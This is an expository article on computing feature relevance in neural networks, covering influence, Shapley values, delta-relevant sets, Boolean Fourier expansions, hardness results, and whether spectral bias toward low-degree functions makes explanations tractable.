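# Does the bias of gradient descent toward simple functions make feature relevance easier to compute?

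## What feature relevance means and why it is hard to compute

Feature relevance is the question of which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. The question is most pressing for neural networks, which give answers without reasons. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes those weights step by step in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples. A doctor whose software flags a scan, or an engineer who suspects that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, wants to know which pixels or measurements the answer depends on. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, describe a boat classifier that actually recognises water. It classifies ordinary photographs of boats correctly, so the fault is visible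 only to someone who can tell that the decision depends on the water.

Most of the theory assumes that an input has n features, each with the value +1 or −1, and that the network is a function f that returns +1 or −1 as its decision. Categorical and continuous features can also be put in this form. *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) gives each category of a categorical feature its own yes-or-no feature, and suggests cutting continuous features into quantiles first. The majority of three bits, Maj3, is a convenient example to work through by hand. It returns whichever value occurs at least twice among x1, x2 and x3.

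### Three definitions of relevance

The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the decision on a random input:

Inf_i(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ f(x with x_i flipped) ], with x uniform over all 2^n inputs.

In Maj3, flipping x1 changes the output exactly when x2 and x3 disagree. That happens on half of all inputs, so each of the three influences is ½. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, counts a feature as relevant whenever its influence is above zero. This threshold is very low. Every feature in the AND of 50 bits is relevant, although each has an influence of about one in 560 trillion. The sum of all the influences is the total influence, or average sensitivity. It ranges from 0 for a constant function to n for parity, the product of all the inputs, where every flip changes the output.

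Influence describes the function as a whole. Someone with a particular scan in hand wants an answer for that scan, and the usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s as a fair way for the players of a cooperative game to divide their joint reward. The players are now the features of one fixed input x, and the reward of a group S of features is

v(S) = E[ f(y) | y_S = x_S ],

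the average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take random ones. The Shapley value of feature i is its average marginal contribution to v:

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when i is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features one at a time. The factorials count these orders. For Maj3 at the input (1,1,1), v is 0 with nothing revealed, ½ after one bit, and 1 after two or three. Each bit is equally likely to be revealed first, second or third, so each has the Shapley value (½ + ½ + 0)/3 = ⅓. At (1,1,−1) the decision is still +1, but the Shapley values are ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓, because the last bit counts against the outcome. The last bit's influence is ½ at both inputs, since influence doesn't depend on the input.

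A δ-relevant set answers a blunter question about the same single input: which few features are enough to settle the decision? Wäldchen and colleagues call a set S δ-relevant for f at x if

P[ f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S ] ≥ δ,

that is, if holding the features in S at their given values and randomising the rest preserves the decision with probability at least δ. At (1,1,1), holding one bit of Maj3 preserves the decision with probability ¾ (it fails only if both of the others come up −1), and holding two bits preserves it with probability 1. So the smallest 0.7-relevant set has one member and the smallest 0.9-relevant set has two. In both cases three different sets do equally well, so there is no such thing as *the* relevant set. Nor does adding features always help. At (1,1,−1), holding x1 alone preserves the decision with probability ¾, while holding x1 and x3 together preserves it with probability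 only ½. Wäldchen and colleagues compare a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog: pixels that cover the cat support the verdict "cat" less well once the set takes in the dog too.

Setting δ = 1 gives what logicians call an implicant, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. This is too strict for images. A small manipulated patch almost anywhere in a picture can change many classifiers' decisions, so a set with an absolute guarantee has to cover most of the picture. Practical methods already allow δ below 1. Anchors, an explanation method from 2018, looks for a condition on the input under which the prediction stays the same under random variation with probability at least δ. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) value δ-relevant sets because they connect Anchors with the stricter logical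 explanations.

The two notions of relevance for a single input, the Shapley value and δ-relevance, both depend on v. The Shapley value divides v among the features. For a ±1 decision, the probability in the definition of δ-relevance equals ½ + ½·f(x)·v(S), so a δ-relevant set S is one for which v(S) is close to the decision f(x).

The formulas above randomise features uniformly and independently. SHAP, a popular family of methods that applies Shapley values to machine learning, instead fills in the missing features from a background sample of training data. Wäldchen and colleagues defend uniform noise with the boat classifier. If the missing features always come from photographs of boats on water, every image completed around a fixed boat contains water, so the decision stays the same and the boat looks relevant when it is not. The drawback of uniform noise is that most of the inputs in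 the average are unlike any the network will receive in practice.

### The Fourier expansion

Every function f of n two-valued inputs has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of products of inputs, the Boolean Fourier expansion (also called the Walsh-Hadamard expansion):

f(x) = Σ over all sets S of f̂(S) · ∏_{i∈S} x_i.

There is one term for each of the 2^n sets of inputs. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all inputs, of f(x) times the product for S, so it measures how closely f tracks that product. For the majority of three bits the expansion is

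Maj3(x) = ½ (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3).

The four squared coefficients are ¼ each and add up to 1, as squared coefficients do for every function with values ±1.

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, and the degree of a function is the largest degree among its products with nonzero coefficients, which for Maj3 is 3. A function can have a high degree even if it is nearly constant. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) gives the example of the AND of n bits, which has degree n but is practically constant on random inputs. Tail weight is a better measure in such cases. It is the sum of squared coefficients above a chosen degree d, as a share of the total. Maj3 has a tail weight of ¼ above degree 1, while AND has an exponentially small tail weight even above degree 0. A function with a small tail weight above a low degree d is *concentrated* on low degree, and Bun proves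 that this holds exactly when some polynomial of degree d approximates the function with small mean squared error.

The mean is taken over random inputs, so it may not describe a particular input. For example, at the input where every bit is true, the probability of preserving the AND function's decision exceeds ½ only if all n features are held fixed, no matter how small the tail weight is.

Sparsity is a different property from low degree. A function is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are not close to zero, whatever their degree. Low-degree functions are also somewhat sparse because, as Gorji and colleagues note, a function of fixed degree d has at most on the order of n^d nonzero coefficients. For n = 100 and d = 3, the exact maximum is 166,751 out of roughly 10^30 possible coefficients. But a sparse function can have high degree. For example, the parity of 100 bits has a single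 nonzero coefficient, at degree 100.

With the expansion in hand, relevance becomes a matter of adding up coefficients. The influence of feature i is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i. For Maj3 that is ¼ from the product x1 alone and ¼ from x1x2x3, which gives ½ again. Total influence weights each squared coefficient by its degree, so O'Donnell reads it as the average degree of the function; for Maj3 it is 3/2. The group reward v(S) keeps only the products that lie wholly inside S, because any product with a randomised feature in it averages to zero. The Shapley value then splits each product's contribution equally among the features in it:

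φ_i = Σ over sets S containing i of f̂(S) · ∏_{j∈S} x_j / |S|,

which at (1,1,1) is ½ − ⅙ = ⅓. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to features with more than two values and to non-uniform distributions, provided the features remain independent. The obstacle in every case is the number of coefficients, which doubles with each extra feature.

### The network and its value function

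Researchers apply the Fourier expansion to two different functions and often switch between them without saying so. One is the network as a function of binary inputs. The other is the value function, which is the model's output on one fixed input as a function of which parts of that input are kept and which are masked. In *SPEX*, a method for explaining large language models, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) treat the six words of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as features. Replacing "never" with a mask token turns the sentiment score from positive to negative. The value function assigns a score to each of the 2^6 patterns of kept and masked words, and its degree describes how many words interact within this one sentence.

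The group reward v(S) is also a value function, but it replaces missing features with random values instead of a mask token. Maj3 illustrates how far the two expansions differ. At (1,1,1), v is 0, ½, 1 and 1 when zero, one, two and three bits are kept. Its expansion over masks has a constant term of 11/16 and coefficients of size 3/16 for each single bit, 1/16 for each pair and 1/16 for all three together. Its tail weight above degree 1 is 1/38, or under 3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for Maj3 itself, because averaging over the random values removes most of the three-way interaction. If masking instead set a bit to −1, the value function would be Maj3 itself, with the full tail.

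(The Shapley values agree by either route. *ProxySPEX* (2025) has a conversion table for value functions, in which φ_i is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S| over the odd-sized sets S containing i, where F(S) is the value function's coefficient. For Maj3 this gives −2(−3/16 + 1/48) = ⅓.)

Evidence about one of these functions carries over only partly to the other. If a network on binary inputs has exactly degree d, every value function made from it by fixing or averaging bits has degree at most d, because masking only replaces variables in the polynomial. There is no such guarantee if the network's weight is merely concentrated on low degrees, because tail weight is an average over all inputs, and the masked versions of a single input may be a small and unusual subset of them. Conversely, a low-degree value function describes the network's behavior only on masked versions of one input, such as a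 sentence or picture. Kang and colleagues write that the value functions of deep networks are sparse and low degree, relying partly on masking experiments, including their own, and partly on work by Yang and Salman and by Valle-Pérez and co-workers. The latter work studies networks with binary inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about value functions.

### The hardness theorem

A problem whose formula has 2^n terms may still have a shortcut, but for δ-relevant sets there is almost certainly none that works for every function. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the problem of deciding, given a circuit f, an input x and a number k, whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists. They proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1. The 2021 journal version extends the result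 to 0 < δ < 1.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP contains the problems where every yes-answer has a certificate that such an algorithm can check, even if finding the certificate is hard. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of all random draws give a yes, where the majority may be as thin as a single draw in 2^n. In NP^PP, yes-answers also have certificates, but checking one requires solving a PP problem. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) note in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that complexity theorists assume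 NP^PP to be significantly harder than either NP or PP.

The PP in the name refers to checking whether a given set is δ-relevant, which means comparing a probability with δ exactly. The NP refers to searching the possible sets for one that passes this check.

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the standard complete problem for NP^PP, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make it true. In the relevance problem, however, the input supplies the values and one chooses only which of them to hold fixed. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the first k variables two copies, one with the value 0 in the input and one with the value 1, so that holding a copy fixed amounts to choosing its value. When a random draw gives the two copies of a variable different values, an extra random bit determines whether the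 circuit flips its output, so those draws split evenly and cannot change the majority. Two further steps change the threshold from ½ to δ and remove any advantage in holding other features fixed.

Checking whether a set of features is δ-relevant is the part of the problem that can be made easier. It is hard only because the true probability may be very close to δ, and few users would care about such a case. Suppose every set is either δ-relevant or not even (δ − γ)-relevant, for some gap γ. Then one can hold the set fixed, randomise the other features 2 ln(3)/γ² times, and count how often the decision stays the same. For γ = 0.1, this takes 220 runs of the network, whatever the number of features, and the chance of error is at most a third. Repeating the test reduces that chance quickly. With the gap, checking drops from PP to BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm solves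 in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error.

Searching for the smallest δ-relevant set remains hard even when the borderline cases are excluded. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of this set within a factor of n^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1 (they write d^(1−α), with d for the number of features). Declaring all n features relevant already achieves a factor of n, so no efficient algorithm does meaningfully better than that in the worst case.

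The proof takes any SAT formula and replaces each variable with the AND of several copies, all of them true in the input. Fixing every copy makes the variable true, while leaving them random makes it almost surely false. The circuit returns true if the formula holds or if every one of a long block of extra variables is true. If the formula has a solution, fixing the copies of the variables that the solution makes true is enough. If it has none, only the long block can keep the output true, and one must fix nearly all of it. For a formula with 100 variables, δ = 0.9 and α = ½, the paper's construction gives a circuit that has either a relevant set of at most 1,000 features or none with fewer than four million. An algorithm that could estimate the size of the smallest relevant set within the stated factor would distinguish these cases and so solve SAT.

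The other two notions of relevance are less difficult. Exact Shapley values are #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula, though efficient approximations exist in some cases. Influence is easier still to estimate. For any function, flipping a feature on a thousand random inputs gives its influence to within a few percentage points. Computation can still be slow in practice. Gorji and colleagues cite industrial systems that need SHAP values for hundreds of millions of predictions, which takes tens of hours each time.

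These hardness results concern arbitrary circuits. They apply to neural networks because a network of comparable size can simulate any circuit, and Macdonald and colleagues add that the hard cases need only a constant number of layers. Limiting depth or weight size therefore does not remove the hardness. But the proof uses networks built by hand around a SAT formula, not trained ones, and the 2019 preprint stresses that a worst-case analysis does not make the task impossible in practice.

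One response is to set general networks aside. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that, for decision trees and several other families of classifier, a polynomial-time algorithm can find sets of features that are minimal only in the sense that no single feature can be removed. Another response is to keep the networks and ask how training affects them. Wäldchen and colleagues raise this at the end of their 2021 paper. After ruling out limits on depth and weights as solutions, they write that the remaining restrictions, which are subtler and depend on the training data, are "not yet well enough understood".

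### The proposal

Researchers have been studying a candidate for such a restriction since about the same time. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The network learned the waves one after another, starting with the low frequencies, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. The paper calls this tendency spectral bias. It concerns ordinary waves on a continuous input. For two-valued inputs, the counterpart of frequency is degree, and spectral bias means that training fits the low-degree products first. Simplicity bias is the broader name for a tendency of networks to compute simple functions, by any of several measures of simplicity.

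Gorji and colleagues make the connection to relevance outright. The "key insight" behind their algorithm for SHAP values is that many models in practical use have a spectral bias, so that a compact Fourier approximation can stand in for the model. Their argument joins two claims:

- *Concentration.* Networks that gradient descent produces have little tail weight above some small degree.
- *Tractability.* When a function has little tail weight above a small degree, an efficient algorithm can compute which features are relevant.

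Trained networks might be concentrated on low degree without this making a small δ-relevant set any easier to find. It is also possible that low-degree functions are easy to explain but the networks people most want explained are not low-degree. The answer may also depend on which function is studied and what kind of explanation is sought. Concentration can hold for a value function but fail for the network it is derived from, and an algorithm that computes Shapley values does not necessarily find small relevant sets.

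## Proofs of what becomes easy when a network has low degree

Influence, Shapley values and the probability in the definition of δ-relevance are all sums over Fourier coefficients, and a function of low degree has far fewer coefficients to add up. But running the network on random inputs and counting outcomes requires no assumptions about the network, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. Low degree mostly helps when this method isn't available.

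### Influence by coefficients and by counting

The rule that a feature's influence is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S containing it has a short proof. Take half the difference between f(x) and the value of f after flipping feature i. The flip reverses the sign of every product that contains x_i and leaves the other products alone, so

½ · [ f(x) − f(x with x_i flipped) ] = Σ over sets S containing i of f̂(S) · ∏_{j∈S} x_j.

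For a ±1 decision, the left side is ±1 when the flip changes the decision and 0 when it doesn't, so its square averages to the influence. The square of the right side averages to the sum of its squared coefficients by Parseval's identity, which is also why the squared coefficients of a ±1 function add up to 1. The two averages are equal, so the influence equals that sum.

Suppose f has tail weight ε above degree d, and we estimate each influence by adding up only the terms of degree d or less. The missing terms are part of the tail, so each estimate is too low by at most ε and never too high. With ε = 0.01, every estimate is within one percentage point of the true influence, provided the low-degree coefficients are exact.

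Counting gets there without the expansion, by running the network on pairs of random inputs that differ only in feature i. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, gives the number of pairs that puts all n influences within η of the truth, except with probability q:

ln(2n/q) / (2η²) pairs for each feature.

For 1,000 features, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, this comes to about 2,400 pairs per feature, or 2.4 million in total. These numbers don't depend on what the network computes. The Fourier route would need half a million coefficients for the same features, even if the degree were only 2.

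The Shapley value of a feature in one given input can be estimated in the same way when missing features take uniform random values. The method puts the features in a random order, keeps those before feature i at their given values, randomises those after it, and compares the output when feature i has its given value with the output when feature i is also randomised. The expected difference is the Shapley value. Each difference lies between −2 and 2, so about 4,200 pairs of runs estimate the Shapley value to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, again for any function. Low degree shortens the coefficient formula for Shapley values, which can then be used for any number of inputs.

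### Learning from examples alone

All this counting needs query access, the ability to run the network on any input one chooses. O'Donnell contrasts it with a weaker kind of access, in which one sees only random inputs and the network's outputs for them. An outsider with a record of a model's past decisions is roughly in this position. Flipping a feature is then impossible, because a sample of random inputs with 1,000 features will practically never contain two that differ in exactly one.

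A low-degree network can be approximated from random examples, because each of its Fourier coefficients is an average over random inputs. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan (around 1990) uses one shared set of examples to estimate the coefficient of every product up to degree d, then adds the terms into a polynomial. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the polynomial's mean squared error as the sum of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients and the weight above degree d, which the algorithm ignores. The function therefore need not have degree exactly d, as long as little of its weight lies above d. The sign of the polynomial disagrees with the network's decision on a share of inputs no larger than this mean squared error.

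The price is the number of coefficients. There are about n^d of them, and their squared errors have to sum to something small, so each one must be very accurate. For functions of exact degree d, the classical guarantee asks for

(2n^d/ε) · ln(2n^d/q) examples

to reach a mean squared error of ε with failure probability q. At 100 features, degree 3, ε = 0.01 and q = 0.01, this comes to about 3.8 billion.

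Influences computed from such a polynomial are also less exact than those from a clean truncation. The square root of each influence is off by at most the square root of the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.01 and a feature's true influence is ½, the computed influence may be anywhere between 0.37 and 0.65.

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, cut the number of examples drastically as far as n is concerned. (Their "random queries" are random examples.) For a function of exact degree d with values between −1 and 1, they need only

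exp(C · d^{3/2} · √(log d)) / ε^{d+1} · log(n/q) examples,

where C is a constant. Their method estimates all the coefficients up to degree d, as before, but keeps only those above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. It works because of the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, a result from the 1930s about the coefficients of bounded polynomials. For a bounded function of degree d, the inequality limits the sum of |f̂(S)|^{2d/(d+1)} by a number that depends on d and not on n. So only a limited number of coefficients can be large, however many features there are, and the small ones contribute little squared weight between them. In the terms of *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024), the spectrum has an influential part and a negligible part.

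The number of examples needed must still grow with n. Given N random examples, features 1 and 2 agree on all of them with probability 2^(−N). When that happens, nobody can tell from the examples whether a network copies feature 1 or feature 2. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use this to prove that a failure probability of about 1/(2n) requires more than log₂ n examples.

The logarithm helps less than it appears to, because the bound also contains the factor 1/ε^{d+1}, which is a hundred million at degree 3 and ε = 0.01. At these values, with the theorem's constants included, the new bound beats the old one only when there are more than a thousand features. The procedure still computes an average for each of the roughly n^d candidate products, so it saves examples but not computing time. The proof also doesn't cover networks with even a small amount of weight above degree d.

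The low-degree algorithm returns nothing useful for a network that computes the parity of 50 unknown features out of 100, because every coefficient below degree 50 is zero. Zhao describes a more general obstacle: to learn arbitrary parities, any method that learns only from approximate averages over examples needs exponentially many averages or exponentially accurate ones. If we know beforehand that the function is a parity, however, we can treat each example as a linear equation over bits. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of learning theory, describes the classical method of solving these equations in polynomial time by Gaussian elimination.

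Low-degree coefficients give very little information about a function with no structure. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (Chen, 2026) proves that if a decision function is chosen uniformly at random, its coefficients up to a given degree almost never determine it, even when that degree is almost half the number of features. With 1,000 features, some other decision function almost certainly has the same coefficients up to degree 440. This follows from a counting argument, because there are far more functions than possible lists of low-degree coefficients. By contrast, threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off, are completely determined by their coefficients of degree 0 and 1.

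All these guarantees also require the examples to be uniformly random, which records of real decisions seldom are. Zhao points out that concentration is always relative to the input distribution, and that changing the distribution can change which functions count as low-degree.

### Searching for the large coefficients

With query access, one can find the large coefficients among all 2^n, which is stronger than estimating coefficients one at a time. Goldreich and Levin discovered the method in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned it into a learning algorithm. Given a threshold τ, the algorithm returns a list of sets that, with high probability, contains every S with |f̂(S)| ≥ τ and no S with |f̂(S)| below τ/2.

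The search works by repeated splitting:

1. Put all 2^n sets into one bucket.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether its sets contain feature 1. In the next round use feature 2, and so on.
3. After each split, estimate the total squared weight of every bucket and throw away those that fall below about τ²/2.
4. After n rounds each surviving bucket holds a single set.

The squared coefficients of a ±1 function add up to 1, so at most 4/τ² buckets can remain after a round. For τ = 0.1, that is 400 buckets, regardless of the number of features.

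The algorithm can estimate the weight of a bucket even when it holds 2^900 sets. After the rounds have dealt with the features in a group J, a bucket holds all the sets that agree with some set S on J. The algorithm draws two random inputs that share the same values outside J, then multiplies together the network's outputs on both inputs and the product for S at each input. The average over many pairs estimates the bucket's total squared weight. Random examples aren't enough, because the two inputs in each pair must match on every feature outside J.

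The search does not depend on degree. It finds the parity of 50 features as easily as a single feature, because each function has a single nonzero coefficient, of size 1. The search needs the weight to be concentrated on a few large coefficients. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a survey, states that if a polynomial number of coefficients carry all but ε of the squared weight, the search finds the important ones and a good approximation follows. A majority vote among 1,001 features fails this condition at any reasonable threshold. Each of its degree-1 coefficients is about 0.025, so a search with τ = 0.1 returns an empty list.

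### Exact degree and yes-or-no output

If a decision f returns only ±1 and has degree exactly d, then every feature has influence either 0 or at least 2^(1−d).

The function that records whether flipping feature i changes the decision, and in which direction, is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, because it consists of the products that contain x_i, with x_i removed. The influence of feature i is the fraction of inputs on which this polynomial is nonzero. A polynomial of degree at most d − 1 that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of all inputs, so every relevant feature has at least that much influence. Nisan and Szegedy used this in 1994 to bound the number of relevant features. Total influence is the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients, so it is at most d. Since each relevant feature contributes at least 2^(1−d), there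 can be at most d · 2^(d−1) of them, however many inputs the network has.

Later work removed the factor d. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018), proved that at most 6.614 · 2^d features can be relevant. Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, lowered the constant to 4.416 and later to 4.394. Both proofs replace influence with a different weight, which for each relevant feature is 2^(−k), where k is the largest degree of any product containing it. Fixing a well-chosen group of at most d³ features eliminates all the products of degree d and reduces the total weight by at most d³/2^d. Repeating this for degree d − 1, d − 2 and so on gives reductions whose sum stays below a constant.

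The exponential growth is real. A decision tree of depth d that asks about a different feature at every branching point has degree d and depends on 2^d − 1 features, and Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks constructed functions with 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2. So a decision of degree 3 depends on at most 12 features, and some depend on 10. At degree 10 the limit is 4,499 and the construction reaches 1,534. (The newer bounds improve on Nisan and Szegedy's only from degree 9 upwards.)

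*An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) extends the result to features with q ≥ 3 possible values, which suits categorical data. With three values per feature, at most 2.854 · 3^d features can be relevant, and a tree construction has (3^d − 1)/2 relevant features.

The gap between 0 and 2^(1−d) is more useful for finding the relevant features than the limit on their number. Without the gap, sampling can never certify that a feature is irrelevant, because its true influence may be tiny, as in the AND of 50 bits. For a function of degree d on n features, the gap ensures that 2^(d−1) · ln(n/q) pairs per feature are enough to find every relevant feature with probability at least 1 − q. For 1,000 features, degree 5 and q = 0.01, that is about 184 pairs per feature, and at most 80 features will remain.

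These proofs require a yes-or-no output. The average of n inputs is a number rather than a yes or no, and it has degree 1 even though all n inputs are relevant, each with an influence of 1/n². Most classifiers compute a numerical score like this and then apply a threshold, but a low-degree score doesn't guarantee a low-degree decision. For example, the majority of n votes is the sign of a degree-1 polynomial, but the majority function itself has degree n when n is odd.

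### Concentration in place of exact degree

Nobody expects a trained network to have exactly degree 5. The proposal allows for a small tail of higher-degree terms, and even that is enough to lose most of the guarantees for exact degree.

Suppose a network with 10,000 features returns x1 unless x2 to x8 are all −1, when it returns the parity of the other 9,992 features. This exception occurs on one input in 128, so the tail weight above degree 8 is 1/128. But flipping any of those 9,992 features changes the decision whenever the exception applies, so all 10,000 features are relevant and the total influence is about 79. If the network had degree exactly 8, its total influence would be at most 8 and at most 1,024 features could be relevant. In general, for a network with n features, a tail weight of ε above degree d limits total influence only to about d + εn, because each unit of tail weight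 can count up to n times.

The same is true of majority, which needs no contrived exception. O'Donnell shows that its weight above some degree that doesn't depend on n is below 0.01, while its total influence grows like √n. With 10,001 voters, the total influence is about 80, and each voter's is about 0.008. Here too, a constant degree can be too large to be useful in a computation. O'Donnell's quick argument gives a degree of 9/ε², which is 90,000 for ε = 0.01, though sharper arguments lower this.

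Concentration on low degrees still limits how many features can have a large influence, though not how many can have any. Each feature's influence is the sum of a part from degrees up to d and a part from the tail. The low-degree parts add up to at most d over all features, and no tail part exceeds ε, so at most d/t features can have an influence of ε + t or more. With d = 5 and ε = 0.01, for example, no more than 125 features can have an influence of 5 per cent or above. A theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor gives a stronger result at degree 1. It shows that a ±1 function with a tail of ε above degree 1 agrees with a function of at most one feature on all but a share of order ε of the inputs. This doesn't rule out majority, which depends on every feature, because its tail above degree 1 is about 36 per cent.

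One can also test for concentration by sampling random inputs, flipping each feature independently with probability η, and recording how often the decision changes. This rate is the noise sensitivity. Random flips multiply the contribution of a degree-k product by (1 − 2η)^k, which shrinks high-degree contributions the most, so a decision that rarely changes can't have much weight at high degrees. In Zhao's version of this bound, the weight at degree 1/η and above is at most 2.32 times the noise sensitivity. For example, if flipping each feature with probability 0.1 changes 2 per cent of decisions, the weight at degree 10 and above is under 5 per cent.

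The same argument proves concentration for some small networks whatever their weights are. A single threshold unit has noise sensitivity of order √η. An AND of k such units, a simple two-layer network, has a tail of at most ε above a degree of order k²/ε², which Kane later improved to log(k)/ε². The low-degree algorithm then runs in time n to that power. For an error of 10 per cent, 1/ε² is already 100, so the theorem proves that learning is possible in principle but has little practical use for real networks.

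### Checking a given set

Is a proposed set S of features δ-relevant for the input x? Holding S fixed and leaving the other features free preserves the decision with probability P = ½ + ½·f(x)·v(S), and v(S) keeps only the products that lie wholly inside S. Written out in coefficients,

P = ½ · ( 1 + f(x) · Σ over sets T inside S of f̂(T) · χ_T(x) ),

where χ_T(x) is short for the product of the inputs in T.

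For a set of 20 features the sum has 1,048,576 terms. At degree 3, only 1,351 of them can be nonzero.

Sampling can also check a candidate set. In the gap version of the problem, which Wäldchen and colleagues analysed, 220 runs of the network are enough for one check with a gap of 0.1. With the coefficients, however, further checks need no more runs. This helps someone who wants to try thousands of candidate sets, although it doesn't help them choose which sets to try.

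Exact low degree can also remove the borderline cases that make an exact check hard. O'Donnell notes that every Fourier coefficient of a ±1 decision tree of depth k is a multiple of 2^(−k). Then v(S) is also a multiple of 2^(−k), and P is a multiple of 2^(−k−1). At depth 5, P is a multiple of 1/64. About 43,000 runs estimate P to within 1/128 with 99 per cent confidence, and rounding the estimate to the nearest 64th then gives the exact value.

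Dropping a small tail is safe for most inputs. Suppose we compute v(S) from an approximation to f whose mean squared error is ε. Averaging over the free features can't increase the mean squared error, so the mean squared error of v(S) over random inputs is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, v(S) is off by more than ½ on at most 4 per cent of inputs, and P is off by half as much as v(S).

But an explanation is about one chosen input. The features in S have 2^|S| possible patterns of values, each with probability 2^(−|S|), and the whole error may fall on the pattern in question. The only general guarantee for a single input is

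error in v(S) ≤ √( ε · 2^|S| ).

For ε = 0.01 and three fixed features, this bound is 0.28. For ten it is 3.2, which is uninformative because v(S) always lies between −1 and 1. The bound is somewhat better if the approximation is f truncated at degree d, because the only products within S that it omits are those with more than d features. There are none if S has at most d features and one if S has d + 1, so with d = 2 the error for three features is at most 0.1. The improvement shrinks as S grows.

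A simple example of the bad case is a network that returns x1, except that it returns −x1 when x2 to x8 are all −1. Its expansion up to degree 1 is 0.984 · x1, with a tail of 3 per cent. At an input where x1 = 1 and the exception applies, the decision is −1, and holding the first eight features fixed preserves it with certainty. The truncated expansion gives a probability of only 0.8 per cent. An average guarantee is weakest for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained.

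### Low degree does not mean few terms

Algorithms that recover a Fourier expansion from queries need the expansion to have few terms, which low degree does not guarantee. Gorji and colleagues conclude from the n^d limit on the number of coefficients that a sparse function approximates the network "for a large enough sparsity factor". This is true, but n^d can be enormous. For example, 1,000 features have about 8 × 10^12 subsets of size five, so an expansion of degree 5 can have far too many terms for a computer to list in an explanation.

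Majority again shows that a function can have most of its squared weight at low degree without having a short list of important terms. About 64 per cent of its squared weight is at degree 1, divided equally among n coefficients, so keeping half of those coefficients captures only about 32 per cent of the total.

Low degree sometimes implies sparsity. A ±1 function of exact degree d can depend on only a limited number of features, however large n is, so the number of its terms also has a limit that doesn't depend on n. Decision trees have a tighter limit, since a tree of depth d has at most 4^d nonzero coefficients. Gorji and colleagues extend this structural limit to ensembles. T trees of depth d have on the order of T · 4^d terms, or about 100,000 for 100 trees of depth 5, regardless of how many features the data have. No theorem about degree gives such a limit for a neural network whose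 tail is small but not zero, so sparsity has to be assumed separately.

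## Proofs of what stays hard when the degree is low

Suppose we know all of a network's Fourier coefficients exactly, and there are few enough to print on a page. We can then compute influences and Shapley values by addition. But finding the few features that best account for an output can still take exponential time, even if no product contains more than two features.

### A score made of pairs

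Take a graph with n vertices, give each vertex a feature x_i with the value +1 or −1, and let the network's score be

F(x) = Σ over edges {i, j} of x_i · x_j.

The input to explain has every feature equal to 1. If the features in a set S are held fixed and the others are randomised, the products inside S each equal 1 and the rest average to 0, so the expected score v(S) is the number of edges inside S.

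A group of k vertices has at most k(k − 1)/2 edges, and it has that many only if every pair is joined, in which case it is called a clique. A method that finds the k features with the highest expected score therefore also determines whether the graph has a clique of k vertices, which is an NP-complete problem. So for scores, degree two is already enough to make the search NP-hard. At degree one, the score is Σ w_i x_i and the expected score with S held fixed is the sum of w_i x_i over S, so it is enough to sort the features by w_i x_i and keep the top k.

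The Shapley values of the edge score are easy to compute. Each product is split equally between its two features, so a feature's Shapley value is half the number of edges at its vertex. But these values can be a poor guide to the best set of features to fix. Suppose the graph has one clique of five vertices and five separate stars, each with a centre joined to 20 leaves. The star centres have Shapley values of 10 and the clique members have 2. Yet fixing the five clique members gives an expected score of 10, while fixing the five centres gives 0, the same as fixing nothing, because no edge joins two centres.

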